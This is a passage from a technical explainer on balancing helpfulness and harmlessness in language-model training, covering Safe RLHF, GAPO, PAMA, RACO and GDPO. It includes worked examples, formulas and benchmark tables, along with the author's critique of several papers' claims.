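Both scores run from 0 to 1, and Meta tagged in advance the prompts that might draw unsafe answers. If the locked-car question is untagged and the full instructions score 0.9 on helpfulness, their reward is 0.14 with a safety score of 0.14, but 0.9 with a safety score of 0.16. Once a response to an untagged prompt passes the minimum safety score, a higher one doesn't increase its reward. Helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on tagged prompts.

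A single reward model trained on both kinds of data would avoid this abrupt switch. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested how well such models work. They trained 54 reward models on helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both from HH-RLHF. The base models were three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human labels on new pairs of the kind it was trained on.

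| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

The mixed models did worse in every case. With SmolLM2, the gap shrank from about six points to one as the models grew, but GPT-2 showed no such trend. It is therefore unclear whether the much larger reward models that developers use today would have this problem.

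Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, which is the share of comparisons the mixed model got right among those that at least one single-purpose model got right. Retention was 96% on one set of ordinary instructions and 87% on refusing offensive requests, but only about 25% on several sets of deliberately misleading answers. The measure is strict for the mixed model, because when two single-purpose models disagree on a pair, one of them is always right.

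Mixed training looks better on XSTest, which contains both dangerous prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous. A reward model should prefer a refusal for the dangerous prompts and an answer for the harmless ones.

| Reward model | Correct when it should prefer refusal | Correct when it should prefer an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
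| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

Each specialist wins on one kind of prompt and fails almost completely on the other, while the mixed model does reasonably well on both. Separate models are better only with a way to choose between them for each prompt, such as Llama 2's rule.

### Neurons that serve both objectives

To find the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons that were most active on each objective's data. Setting these neurons to zero in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, the same procedure lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They conclude that these neurons promote one objective and often suppress the other.

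A simpler explanation for much of this is that the damage made the harmlessness models' scores noisier, which should move their accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose from 6% to 33% on the XSTest prompts that deserve an answer and fell from 99% to 71% on those that deserve a refusal.

A second experiment gives better evidence of conflict. The neurons selected for the two objectives overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% by chance. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of the shared neurons into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. They scored each task 1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The copies showed clear opposition only on harmlessness tasks, where the average score was −0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. The average on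 helpfulness tasks was −0.04.

### Safe RLHF: a limit on expected harm

Llama 2's rule sets a minimum for each response. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a limit for the model as a whole. A reward model r scores helpfulness, and a cost model c scores harm, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones. Training maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit d:

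$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d \le 0$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and J_R is the expected reward minus the usual KL penalty. Gradient methods can't handle the constraint directly, so Safe RLHF moves it into the objective with a multiplier λ, which must not be negative:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\, J_C(\theta)$$

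Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, J_C is positive, and the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the lowest L the opponent can reach is J_R. Maximising L against this opponent is therefore the same as maximising helpfulness within the limit.

In practice, training alternates between two steps. PPO improves the policy on the combined reward r − λc, and then λ moves in the direction that lowers L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −J_C, so in its simplest form the second step is

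$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\, J_C\big)$$

where α is a step size. Take a limit of 0, a starting λ of 1 and an α of 0.1. Suppose the lock-opening instructions have a reward of 8 and a cost of 4, and the refusal a reward of 1 and a cost of −2.

| Batch | Average cost | New λ | Instructions: 8 − 4λ | Refusal: 1 + 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
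| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The first batch is too harmful, so λ rises and the refusal now scores higher than the instructions. By the third batch, the model is well within the limit, and λ falls. One more batch with an average cost of −1 would lower λ to 1.1, and the instructions would again score higher, at 3.6 to 3.2. The multiplier adjusts to harm only after it has occurred, so the model can swing between too much caution and too little.

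At any point in training, Safe RLHF maximises a weighted sum. Dividing r − λc by 1 + λ gives harmlessness a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which starts at 0.50 in the table, rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.55. The advantage over fixed weights is that the developer chooses a tolerable level of harm and training finds the weights.

However, the limit applies only to the average cost, so a model can meet it and still give many harmful responses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025, not the SIPO team) ran Safe RLHF on Mistral-7B in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. On the test prompts, the starting model's average cost was already −1.78, within the limit of zero, but 31% of its responses were harmful. With λ starting at 1 and a step size of 0.01, a batch with this average cost lowers λ by 0.018, so training puts less weight on safety from the start. Safe RLHF more than doubled the helpfulness score,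 but the share of harmless responses barely changed, from 69.2% to 68.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that λ fell too quickly. A developer who wanted a safer model would have set the limit below zero, which the comparison did not test.

### Gradients that pull apart

GAPO (Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization) searches for updates that improve both objectives instead of imposing a limit. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises an objective fastest. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative and means that a small step along one lowers the other objective.

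Suppose a model has only two parameters. The helpfulness gradient is h = (4, 0), and the safety gradient is s = (−0.6, 0.8), which is a quarter as long. Their dot product is −2.4, so they conflict. Their plain average is (1.7, 0.4). An update's dot product with a gradient gives the change in that objective per unit of learning rate, so updating along the average raises helpfulness by 6.8 and lowers safety by 0.7.

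An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), looks for the shortest vector among all the weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If the shortest vector has zero length, the model is at a Pareto-critical point. Otherwise, a small enough step along it improves every objective. With two gradients, we can draw a line through their tips and find the point on it nearest the origin. If this point lies between the tips, the shortest vector ends there. This vector is perpendicular to the line, so it has the same dot product with both gradients, and a small step along it improves both objectives by the same amount.

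In the example, MGDA puts 16% of the weight on helpfulness and 84% on safety. Li and colleagues object that the shorter gradient dominates the update, although a short gradient often belongs to an objective with little left to gain. GAPO therefore rescales each gradient before solving the same problem:

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^{p}}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2$$

With p = 1, every gradient has length one. With p = 2, long gradients become short and short ones long.

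| Method | Update | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.70, 0.40) | 6.80 | −0.70 |
| MGDA | (0.12, 0.68) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.12, 0.12) | 0.47 | 0.03 |

Both versions of GAPO still improve both objectives. With p = 1, the objective with the longer gradient gains 4 times as much as the other, which is the ratio of the gradients' lengths. With p = 2, it gains 16 times as much, which is the square of that ratio. This is useful if a long gradient means that an objective needs more work, but a gradient may also be long because its reward model scores on a wider scale. With p = 1, the direction of the update doesn't depend on that scale, which is an advantage over both MGDA and a weighted sum.

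With two objectives and p = 1, GAPO averages the two rescaled gradients equally, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is halfway between them. It needs to search for weights only when p = 2 or there are more than two objectives.

The paper's appendix gives a different update, which applies the weights to the original losses without rescaling them. With two objectives and p = 1, this would be the plain average in the first row of the table, which makes safety worse. The difference is probably a misprint, since the appendix also gives the KL penalty the wrong sign for the safety reward. Reimplementations of GAPO should rescale the gradients in the update as well.

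Storing a full gradient for each objective takes too much memory, so GAPO computes the weights from the last layer's gradients alone. This also weakens the guarantee in practice, because an update that improves both objectives through that layer may still harm one through the rest of the network.

### What GAPO gained

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and also tested it on HH-RLHF. The table gives average reward-model scores, where higher is better for both qualities. Fast RL uses a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

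| Method | PKU: helpful | PKU: harmless | PKU: harmless share | HH: helpful | HH: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% | 12.37 | 8.54 |
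| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% | 12.87 | 9.58 |

GAPO beat Safe RLHF, Fast RL and MGDA on both objectives and both datasets. Its lead over MGDA on PKU-SafeRLHF was small for helpfulness but about two points for harmlessness with p = 1. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GAPO scored about two points lower on helpfulness than PPO trained for helpfulness alone, although Li and colleagues say it keeps the same level of helpfulness. On HH-RLHF, it scored about three points higher, perhaps because the helpfulness-only model had overfit to its training prompts.

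The same reward models guided the training and scored the results, so Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each model with the starting model, judging helpfulness on 129 prompts and harmlessness on 83 others. GAPO with p = 1 again beat Safe RLHF and came close to each single-objective model on that model's own objective. It also did much better than GAPO with p = 2, a difference that had not appeared in the reward model scores.

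One example shows the limits of the helpfulness score. When asked for the area of a 20-sided die, most of the models used the formula for a flat 20-sided polygon. GAPO with p = 1 correctly added the areas of 20 triangles, but gave the total for one-inch edges as 43.3 square inches instead of 8.7.

For users who want unequal weights, a variant called P-GAPO multiplies each unit-length gradient by its objective's weight and adds the results. This gives up the guarantee, since a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness in the two-parameter example produces the update (0.68, 0.16), which lowers safety by 0.28. On PKU-SafeRLHF, P-GAPO mostly did better than PPO on a weighted sum of rewards at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods had better Pareto fronts than rewarded soups.

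### PAMA: following the smallest advantage

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which uses the advantages PPO has already calculated instead of computing a gradient for each objective. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero and then solves MGDA's problem for the resulting numbers. The solution is the smallest of these numbers. A token with advantages of 3 and 1 gets an update of strength 1, and a token with 3 and −2 gets none. Like RCS, PAMA therefore learns only from cases where the objectives agree.

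Choosing the weights this way takes almost no computation. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, He and Maghsudi count ten operations, compared with about a trillion for MGDA. The update still requires a full backward pass through the model.

GPT-2 was trained to write film reviews that were both positive and long. PAMA's average sentiment score was 2.32, compared with 1.62 for a weighted sum and 1.47 for an approximate version of MGDA, and PAMA also did best on length. In single runs with LLaMA-2-7B, it raised harmlessness and length more steadily than the other methods did. Sentiment and length are a weak test of balancing objectives, since a review can easily be both positive and long.

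The approximate MGDA baseline chooses its weights from the advantages in the same way as PAMA. The main difference is that it makes tokens less likely when they do worse than expected on both objectives, while PAMA ignores those tokens. That seems a small change to explain such a large gap. He and Maghsudi also prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-critical point, but the proof applies to the losses without negative advantages. An update can be zero under those losses even when both original rewards could still improve.

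### RACO: correcting the gradients of stored pairs

GAPO and PAMA need reward models and fresh rollouts. Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives (RACO), from Chen and colleagues, applies a similar idea in DPO. It needs only stored preference pairs labeled for each objective, whereas MODPO also needs a reward model.

RACO builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and allows a limited correction. Among all updates within a certain distance of the weighted sum, CAGrad picks the one that most improves whichever objective gains least. For each batch, RACO does the following:

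1. It computes each objective's DPO gradient g_i and their weighted sum g₀ = Σ w_i g_i, using the user's weights w.
2. It finds the correction weights p, which sum to one and minimise G_p · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G_p‖, where G_p = Σ p_i g_i. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.
3. It lowers any p_i that exceeds the user's weight w_i to w_i.
4. It scales the resulting mixture of gradients to length c‖g₀‖, adds it to g₀, and moves the parameters against the total, since these are gradients of losses.

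With two objectives, the second step has an exact solution that takes little computation. Chen and colleagues added the third step to CAGrad. Without this step, the correction protects whichever objective is doing worst, even if the user hardly cares about it.

They illustrate this with two prompts on which the objectives disagree completely and weights of 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad gives the first objective 69% of the correction, which then points partly against the weighted gradient. RACO cuts this objective's correction weight from 0.69 to 0.05 and leaves the other's at 0.31. This doesn't quite ensure, as Chen and colleagues say it does, that no objective counts for more than the user's weight. The fourth step restores the length of the correction, so only the ratio of the correction weights matters. A ratio of 0.05 to 0.31 gives the first objective 14% of the correction, nearly three times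 its weight.

The example also shows what happens to the losses, where lower is better:

| Method | Steps | Loss 1 (weight 0.05) | Loss 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad | 1 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO | 1 | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum | 100 | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 100 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
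| RACO | 100 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only CAGrad improves both objectives in the first step. RACO worsens the less important objective more than the plain weighted sum does. After 100 steps, the plain weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss, 0.20, which is about the lowest possible in this example, while RACO's loss is still falling toward that value. Clipping therefore keeps the update closer to the user's weights but loses the joint improvement that CAGrad was designed to provide.

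### What the convergence theorem promises

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate η, any point where RACO settles is a critical point of the weighted loss L_w, and therefore Pareto critical. After T steps, the smallest squared gradient so far satisfies

$$\min_{t<T}\|\nabla L_w(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}$$

The theorem does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal model. It also assumes exact gradients, while real training estimates them from small batches. It does not show how well the trade-off carries over to new prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge all three limits.

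Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss has the same kind of guarantee. Setting c to zero turns RACO into that method and gives a smaller bound, while setting c to 0.8 makes the bound 2.8 times as large. The theorem therefore shows that the correction doesn't prevent convergence, but it doesn't explain why RACO would find better trade-offs than a weighted sum. A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, clipping gives a stronger guarantee of progress on the weighted loss in each step than CAGrad has without clipping.

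### RACO on Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The case for RACO therefore depends on its experiments. Chen and colleagues compared it with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another multi-objective method that doesn't use reward models. They tested five weightings, with the weight on one objective ranging from 0.2 to 0.8.

The first task was to write good, short summaries of Reddit posts. In each pair of summaries, the quality label favoured the one annotators had chosen as better, and the conciseness label favoured the shorter one. The two labels conflicted in 60% of about 93,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues used held-out pairs to measure how strongly each model favoured the preferred summary on each objective. With Qwen3-4B and unequal weights, RACO improved both objectives, while the other methods generally improved the more heavily weighted one and made the other worse. With Llama-3.1-8B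 and a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. RACO had the best Pareto front with both models.

Under this measure, the scores for the two objectives on a conflicting pair always add up to one, so any rise in the overall total must come from pairs on which the labels agree. RACO's advantage here is therefore that it learns more from those pairs. RCS is designed to do the same by discarding the conflicting ones.

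RACO also had the better Pareto front when separate judge models scored newly generated summaries for quality and faithfulness to the post, again with both Qwen and Llama. Its lead was largest when the objectives were weighted most unequally.

To test RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on BeaverTails. RACO generally had a better Pareto front. At high harmlessness weights, it was slightly less harmless than the other methods but much more helpful. In one prompt, a user planned to break the brakes on an annoying person's bike. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the Gemma base model trained with AMoPO called this a great plan, while the one trained with RACO told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the person.

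GPT-5.1 also compared the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With the instruction-tuned Qwen model, RACO won 51% to 79% of comparisons. With the instruction-tuned Gemma model, it won 46% to 49% at helpfulness weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and 55% and 64% at 0.8. The published percentages all fit a test of 83 prompts, the number in the Safe RLHF set from which the grading instructions come. With so few prompts, a result within about 11 points of 50% could be chance, which includes most of the instruction-tuned Gemma results.

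Clipping helped most at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and made little difference at equal weights, where RACO rarely needs it. Chen and colleagues set c to 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for the base models. On Qwen, results changed little for c between 0.35 and 0.45. But c varied widely across models, which suggests that a developer would have to tune it again for each new one.

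## Reinforcement learning with several rewards at once: GDPO

GAPO and PAMA combine the objectives under PPO. Developers who use GRPO usually add up the rewards and treat the total as a single reward. The paper *GDPO*, which NVIDIA released in January 2026 and published at ICML, shows that this can give very different outcomes the same advantage, a problem known as reward collapse. Its remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately before adding them up.

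### How different outcomes get the same advantage

The collapse comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, the last step of GRPO's normalisation. NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO*, the project page for the method, illustrates the problem with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards worth one point each. If the rollouts earn totals of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second rollout earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. Each rollout's distance from the mean doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

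GDPO applies the same normalisation to each reward k separately, adds the results with weights w, and then normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts:

$$A_n = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,n} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}, \qquad \hat A_n = \frac{A_n - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

A reward on which all the rollouts in a group score the same contributes nothing. With both weights set to one, the example comes out as follows before the batch step:

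| First rollout passes | Second rollout passes | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test | One test | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Neither test | Both tests | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| One test | Both tests | 1, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Only the first test | Only the second test | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If a batch consisted of the first three rows, the batch step would turn these values into ±0.65, ±1.29 and ±0.65, so the middle pair would still be twice as large as each of the others. The batch step stops advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some of NVIDIA's runs without it failed to converge.

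With two rollouts, the collapse changes only how strongly a prompt counts, since GRPO still favours the better response. In larger groups, it can also hide differences between responses. Suppose the two rewards are for a short answer and a correct one, and the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Short | Correct | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | No | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
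| Q | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| R | Yes | No | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| S | No | Yes | 1 | −0.50 | −0.63 |

GDPO separates S from P and R, but it ranks the long correct answer below the short wrong ones. This happens because only one of the four answers is long, and normalisation magnifies unusual results. Each failure therefore counts for more as a model meets an objective more reliably. In a group of 16 rollouts, for example, the gap between passing and failing a test is about 1.9 after normalisation if 8 pass, and 4.0 if 15 pass.

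### The case with three rollouts

The first version of the paper also discusses three rollouts with rewards r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, although the paper presents this as a case where GDPO's advantages differ from zero. The normalised values are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, so they cancel. The same happens whenever two pass-or-fail rewards are exact opposites. The project page includes the two-rollout example but not this one.

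The two algorithms do differ here if the weights are unequal. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, GRPO's totals are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which it normalises to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15), the same advantages it would give without the second reward. It would also give these advantages with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. GDPO gives (0.12, 0.12, −0.23) before the batch step, in proportion to the difference between the weights. GDPO therefore follows the developer's weights more closely when rewards conflict.

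### Tool calling

In tool calling, a model has to pick the right function and fill in its arguments. NVIDIA trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 100 steps with four rollouts per prompt. One reward scored the correctness of the call from −3 to 3, and the other was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 if it didn't. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL).

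| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

GDPO does better on both measures. Some of the gain may have a simpler explanation than preventing reward collapse. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so it tends to dominate GRPO's total, and normalising the two separately makes their influence more equal. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO would be an easier way to prevent the collapse in the two-rollout example, but the 1.5B model trained that way never learned the format, scoring 0% on it.

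### Mathematics

The mathematics runs used two pass-or-fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens, so a difference in range between them can't explain the results. Training lasted 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit, both in per cent.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
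|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | MATH | 84.3 / 35.0 | 83.6 / 1.5 | 86.2 / 0.8 |
| | AIME | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| | AMC | 62.0 / 67.5 | 64.5 / 3.2 | 69.0 / 2.3 |
| | Minerva | 38.4 / 51.4 | 43.5 / 1.7 | 44.0 / 0.3 |
| | Olympiad | 44.1 / 70.1 | 44.3 / 2.6 | 46.6 / 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | MATH | 93.6 / 26.0 | 94.1 / 0.5 | 93.9 / 0.1 |
| | AIME | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
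| | AMC | 82.9 / 57.2 | 83.8 / 0.6 | 84.0 / 0.3 |
| | Minerva | 49.8 / 41.8 | 53.2 / 0.2 | 53.8 / 0.1 |
| | Olympiad | 58.2 / 60.6 | 60.2 / 1.1 | 59.7 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MATH | 94.6 / 11.3 | 93.9 / 0.8 | 93.9 / 0.1 |
| | AIME | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |
| | AMC | 84.5 / 33.9 | 85.2 / 0.7 | 84.3 / 0.1 |
| | Minerva | 50.7 / 9.1 | 52.4 / 0.3 | 51.9 / 0.1 |
| | Olympiad | 65.7 / 41.3 | 66.8 / 1.6 | 67.5 / 1.0 |

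GDPO has fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 rows of results. It is also more accurate in ten rows, but GRPO is more accurate in four and they tie in one. The claim in the abstract of *GDPO* that the new method consistently outperforms GRPO in all settings therefore holds for length but not for accuracy. GDPO's tighter control of length is to be expected from its normalisation, which gives the rare long response a large penalty once nearly all responses are short.

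On AIME, the hardest of these benchmarks, all three models become less accurate after training with either algorithm. Before training, the models exceeded 4,000 tokens on most AIME problems, so the limit probably cuts off reasoning they need. Accuracy falls less with GDPO than with GRPO, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so gaps of two or three points could be chance.

### Coding

The coding runs also used DeepSeek-R1-7B as the base model and 16 rollouts. The model earned rewards for the share of test cases it passed, for staying within the length limit while passing every test, and, in half the runs, for code that ran without errors. Each cell gives the pass rate, the share of overlong responses and the share of programs with bugs, as percentages.

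| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 28.1 / 73.9 / 32.9 | 67.2 / 5.2 / 25.0 | 68.3 / 5.0 / 23.5 | 68.1 / 11.2 / 20.3 | 67.8 / 8.5 / 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 47.3 / 83.0 / 29.7 | 63.2 / 14.2 / 14.1 | 65.8 / 14.3 / 13.2 | 65.6 / 19.3 / 3.9 | 65.6 / 15.8 / 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 46.5 / 82.8 / 27.8 | 68.1 / 18.1 / 7.0 | 71.2 / 18.4 / 5.6 | 69.5 / 16.9 / 2.5 | 69.4 / 13.6 / 1.8 |
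| Taco | 28.1 / 78.0 / 48.9 | 45.1 / 11.8 / 37.7 | 48.4 / 10.8 / 36.2 | 44.4 / 14.7 / 30.0 | 45.1 / 10.6 / 28.0 |

With two rewards, GDPO has a higher pass rate than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by one to three points. Adding the third reward lowers GDPO's pass rate on all four and raises GRPO's on three, so their pass rates end up about equal. GDPO still does better on length and bugs.

### Why lowering a weight often changes little

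In the mathematics runs, the models earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, and their accuracy dropped at first. The obvious response is to give length a smaller weight. NVIDIA tried this with the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at one. It then repeated the test with a conditional reward, which pays for a short response only if the answer is also correct. These are the results on AIME, again as accuracy and overlong responses:

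| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Without the condition, halving the weight on the length reward has almost no effect on answer length. In GRPO, this is partly because of normalisation. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, their total rewards are either zero or the length weight, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight. Short answers then get the same advantage at a weight of 0.25 as at 1.0. GDPO scales the length advantage by its weight, but a model can shorten its answer to any problem, so even a smaller advantage teaches it to give short answers well before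 step 500.

The conditional reward removes the incentive to give short, wrong answers. In the example with four answers, P and R now receive no reward, and GDPO's advantage for S, the long correct answer, rises from −0.63 to 0.37. With equal weights, AIME accuracy under GDPO rises from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of responses that exceed the length limit also rises, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Across all five benchmarks, GDPO's average accuracy rises from 68.8% to 70.4%, while GRPO's stays at 68.3% even though its share of overlong responses increases from 0.9% to 10.7%.

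The condition also makes adjusting the weights effective again. Under GRPO, each reduction in weight produces more long answers. Under GDPO, nearly all of the change on AIME occurs between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, so the control is still uneven.

Llama 2's reward rule is also conditional, since helpfulness counts on most prompts only if the response is safe enough. Making the easy reward depend on the hard one, as NVIDIA does, would be a mistake here. Safety is the easy reward because a model can earn it by refusing, but if safety counted only for helpful answers, the model would get no reward for refusing when it should.

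### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor whenever a checkpoint extends the Pareto front. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor, as it cancelled the doubling in NVIDIA's example. Unless they changed the normalisation, the differences in their GRPO results are probably due to chance.

The factor does matter under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that normally skips this division. With weights that favoured accuracy, the factor raised average accuracy on mathematics from 0.789 to 0.805, shortened responses from 837 to 827 tokens and improved clarity from 0.977 to 0.988. With equal weights, it shortened responses but reduced accuracy and clarity.

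The second method changes the relative weights, and normalisation doesn't cancel this change. It uses gradients to estimate how much learning each objective improves the model overall, then shifts weight towards the objectives that help most. With Qwen3-8B and GRPO, it produced better Pareto fronts for accuracy, length and clarity than fixed weights did, from all three starting weightings.

Gradients for each objective take a lot of compute. *SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) instead sets each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation (CV), which is its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch. For a pass-or-fail reward, the CV falls as the pass rate rises. A reward that 90% of responses earn has a CV of 0.33 and one that 20% earn has a CV of 2, so their weights are 0.14 and 0.86.

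SAW is partly a response to the way GDPO magnifies small differences in reward. He et al. give an example with four rollouts in which the model has nearly mastered one reward, so that reward varies by only 0.05. GDPO turns this noise into advantages of ±1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a reward the model is still learning. As a result, the best two responses are ranked in the wrong order.

The gains from SAW were small. On a later version of BFCL, accuracy for the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model rose from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For the 3B model, it rose from 36.3% to 36.4% with GRPO and from 35.6% to 36.6% with GDPO. SAW did slightly worse than the unweighted version in some categories, including live tasks with GRPO on the 3B model.

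The CV is also an imperfect measure of how much the model can still learn from a reward. Adding one point to every score of a reward with a mean of 1 halves its CV, although the reward distinguishes between responses as well as before. If SAW were applied to harmlessness, the weight on harmlessness would shrink as the model became safer and recover only after the model started giving harmful responses again.

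### Correlated rewards: CorrGRPO

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep GRPO's summed reward and change what it is divided by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward with a wide range can dominate GRPO's denominator. In an example with three rewards, the one with the widest range accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations ρ, which don't depend on the range:

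$$A_n = \frac{\sum_k \big(r_{k,n} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

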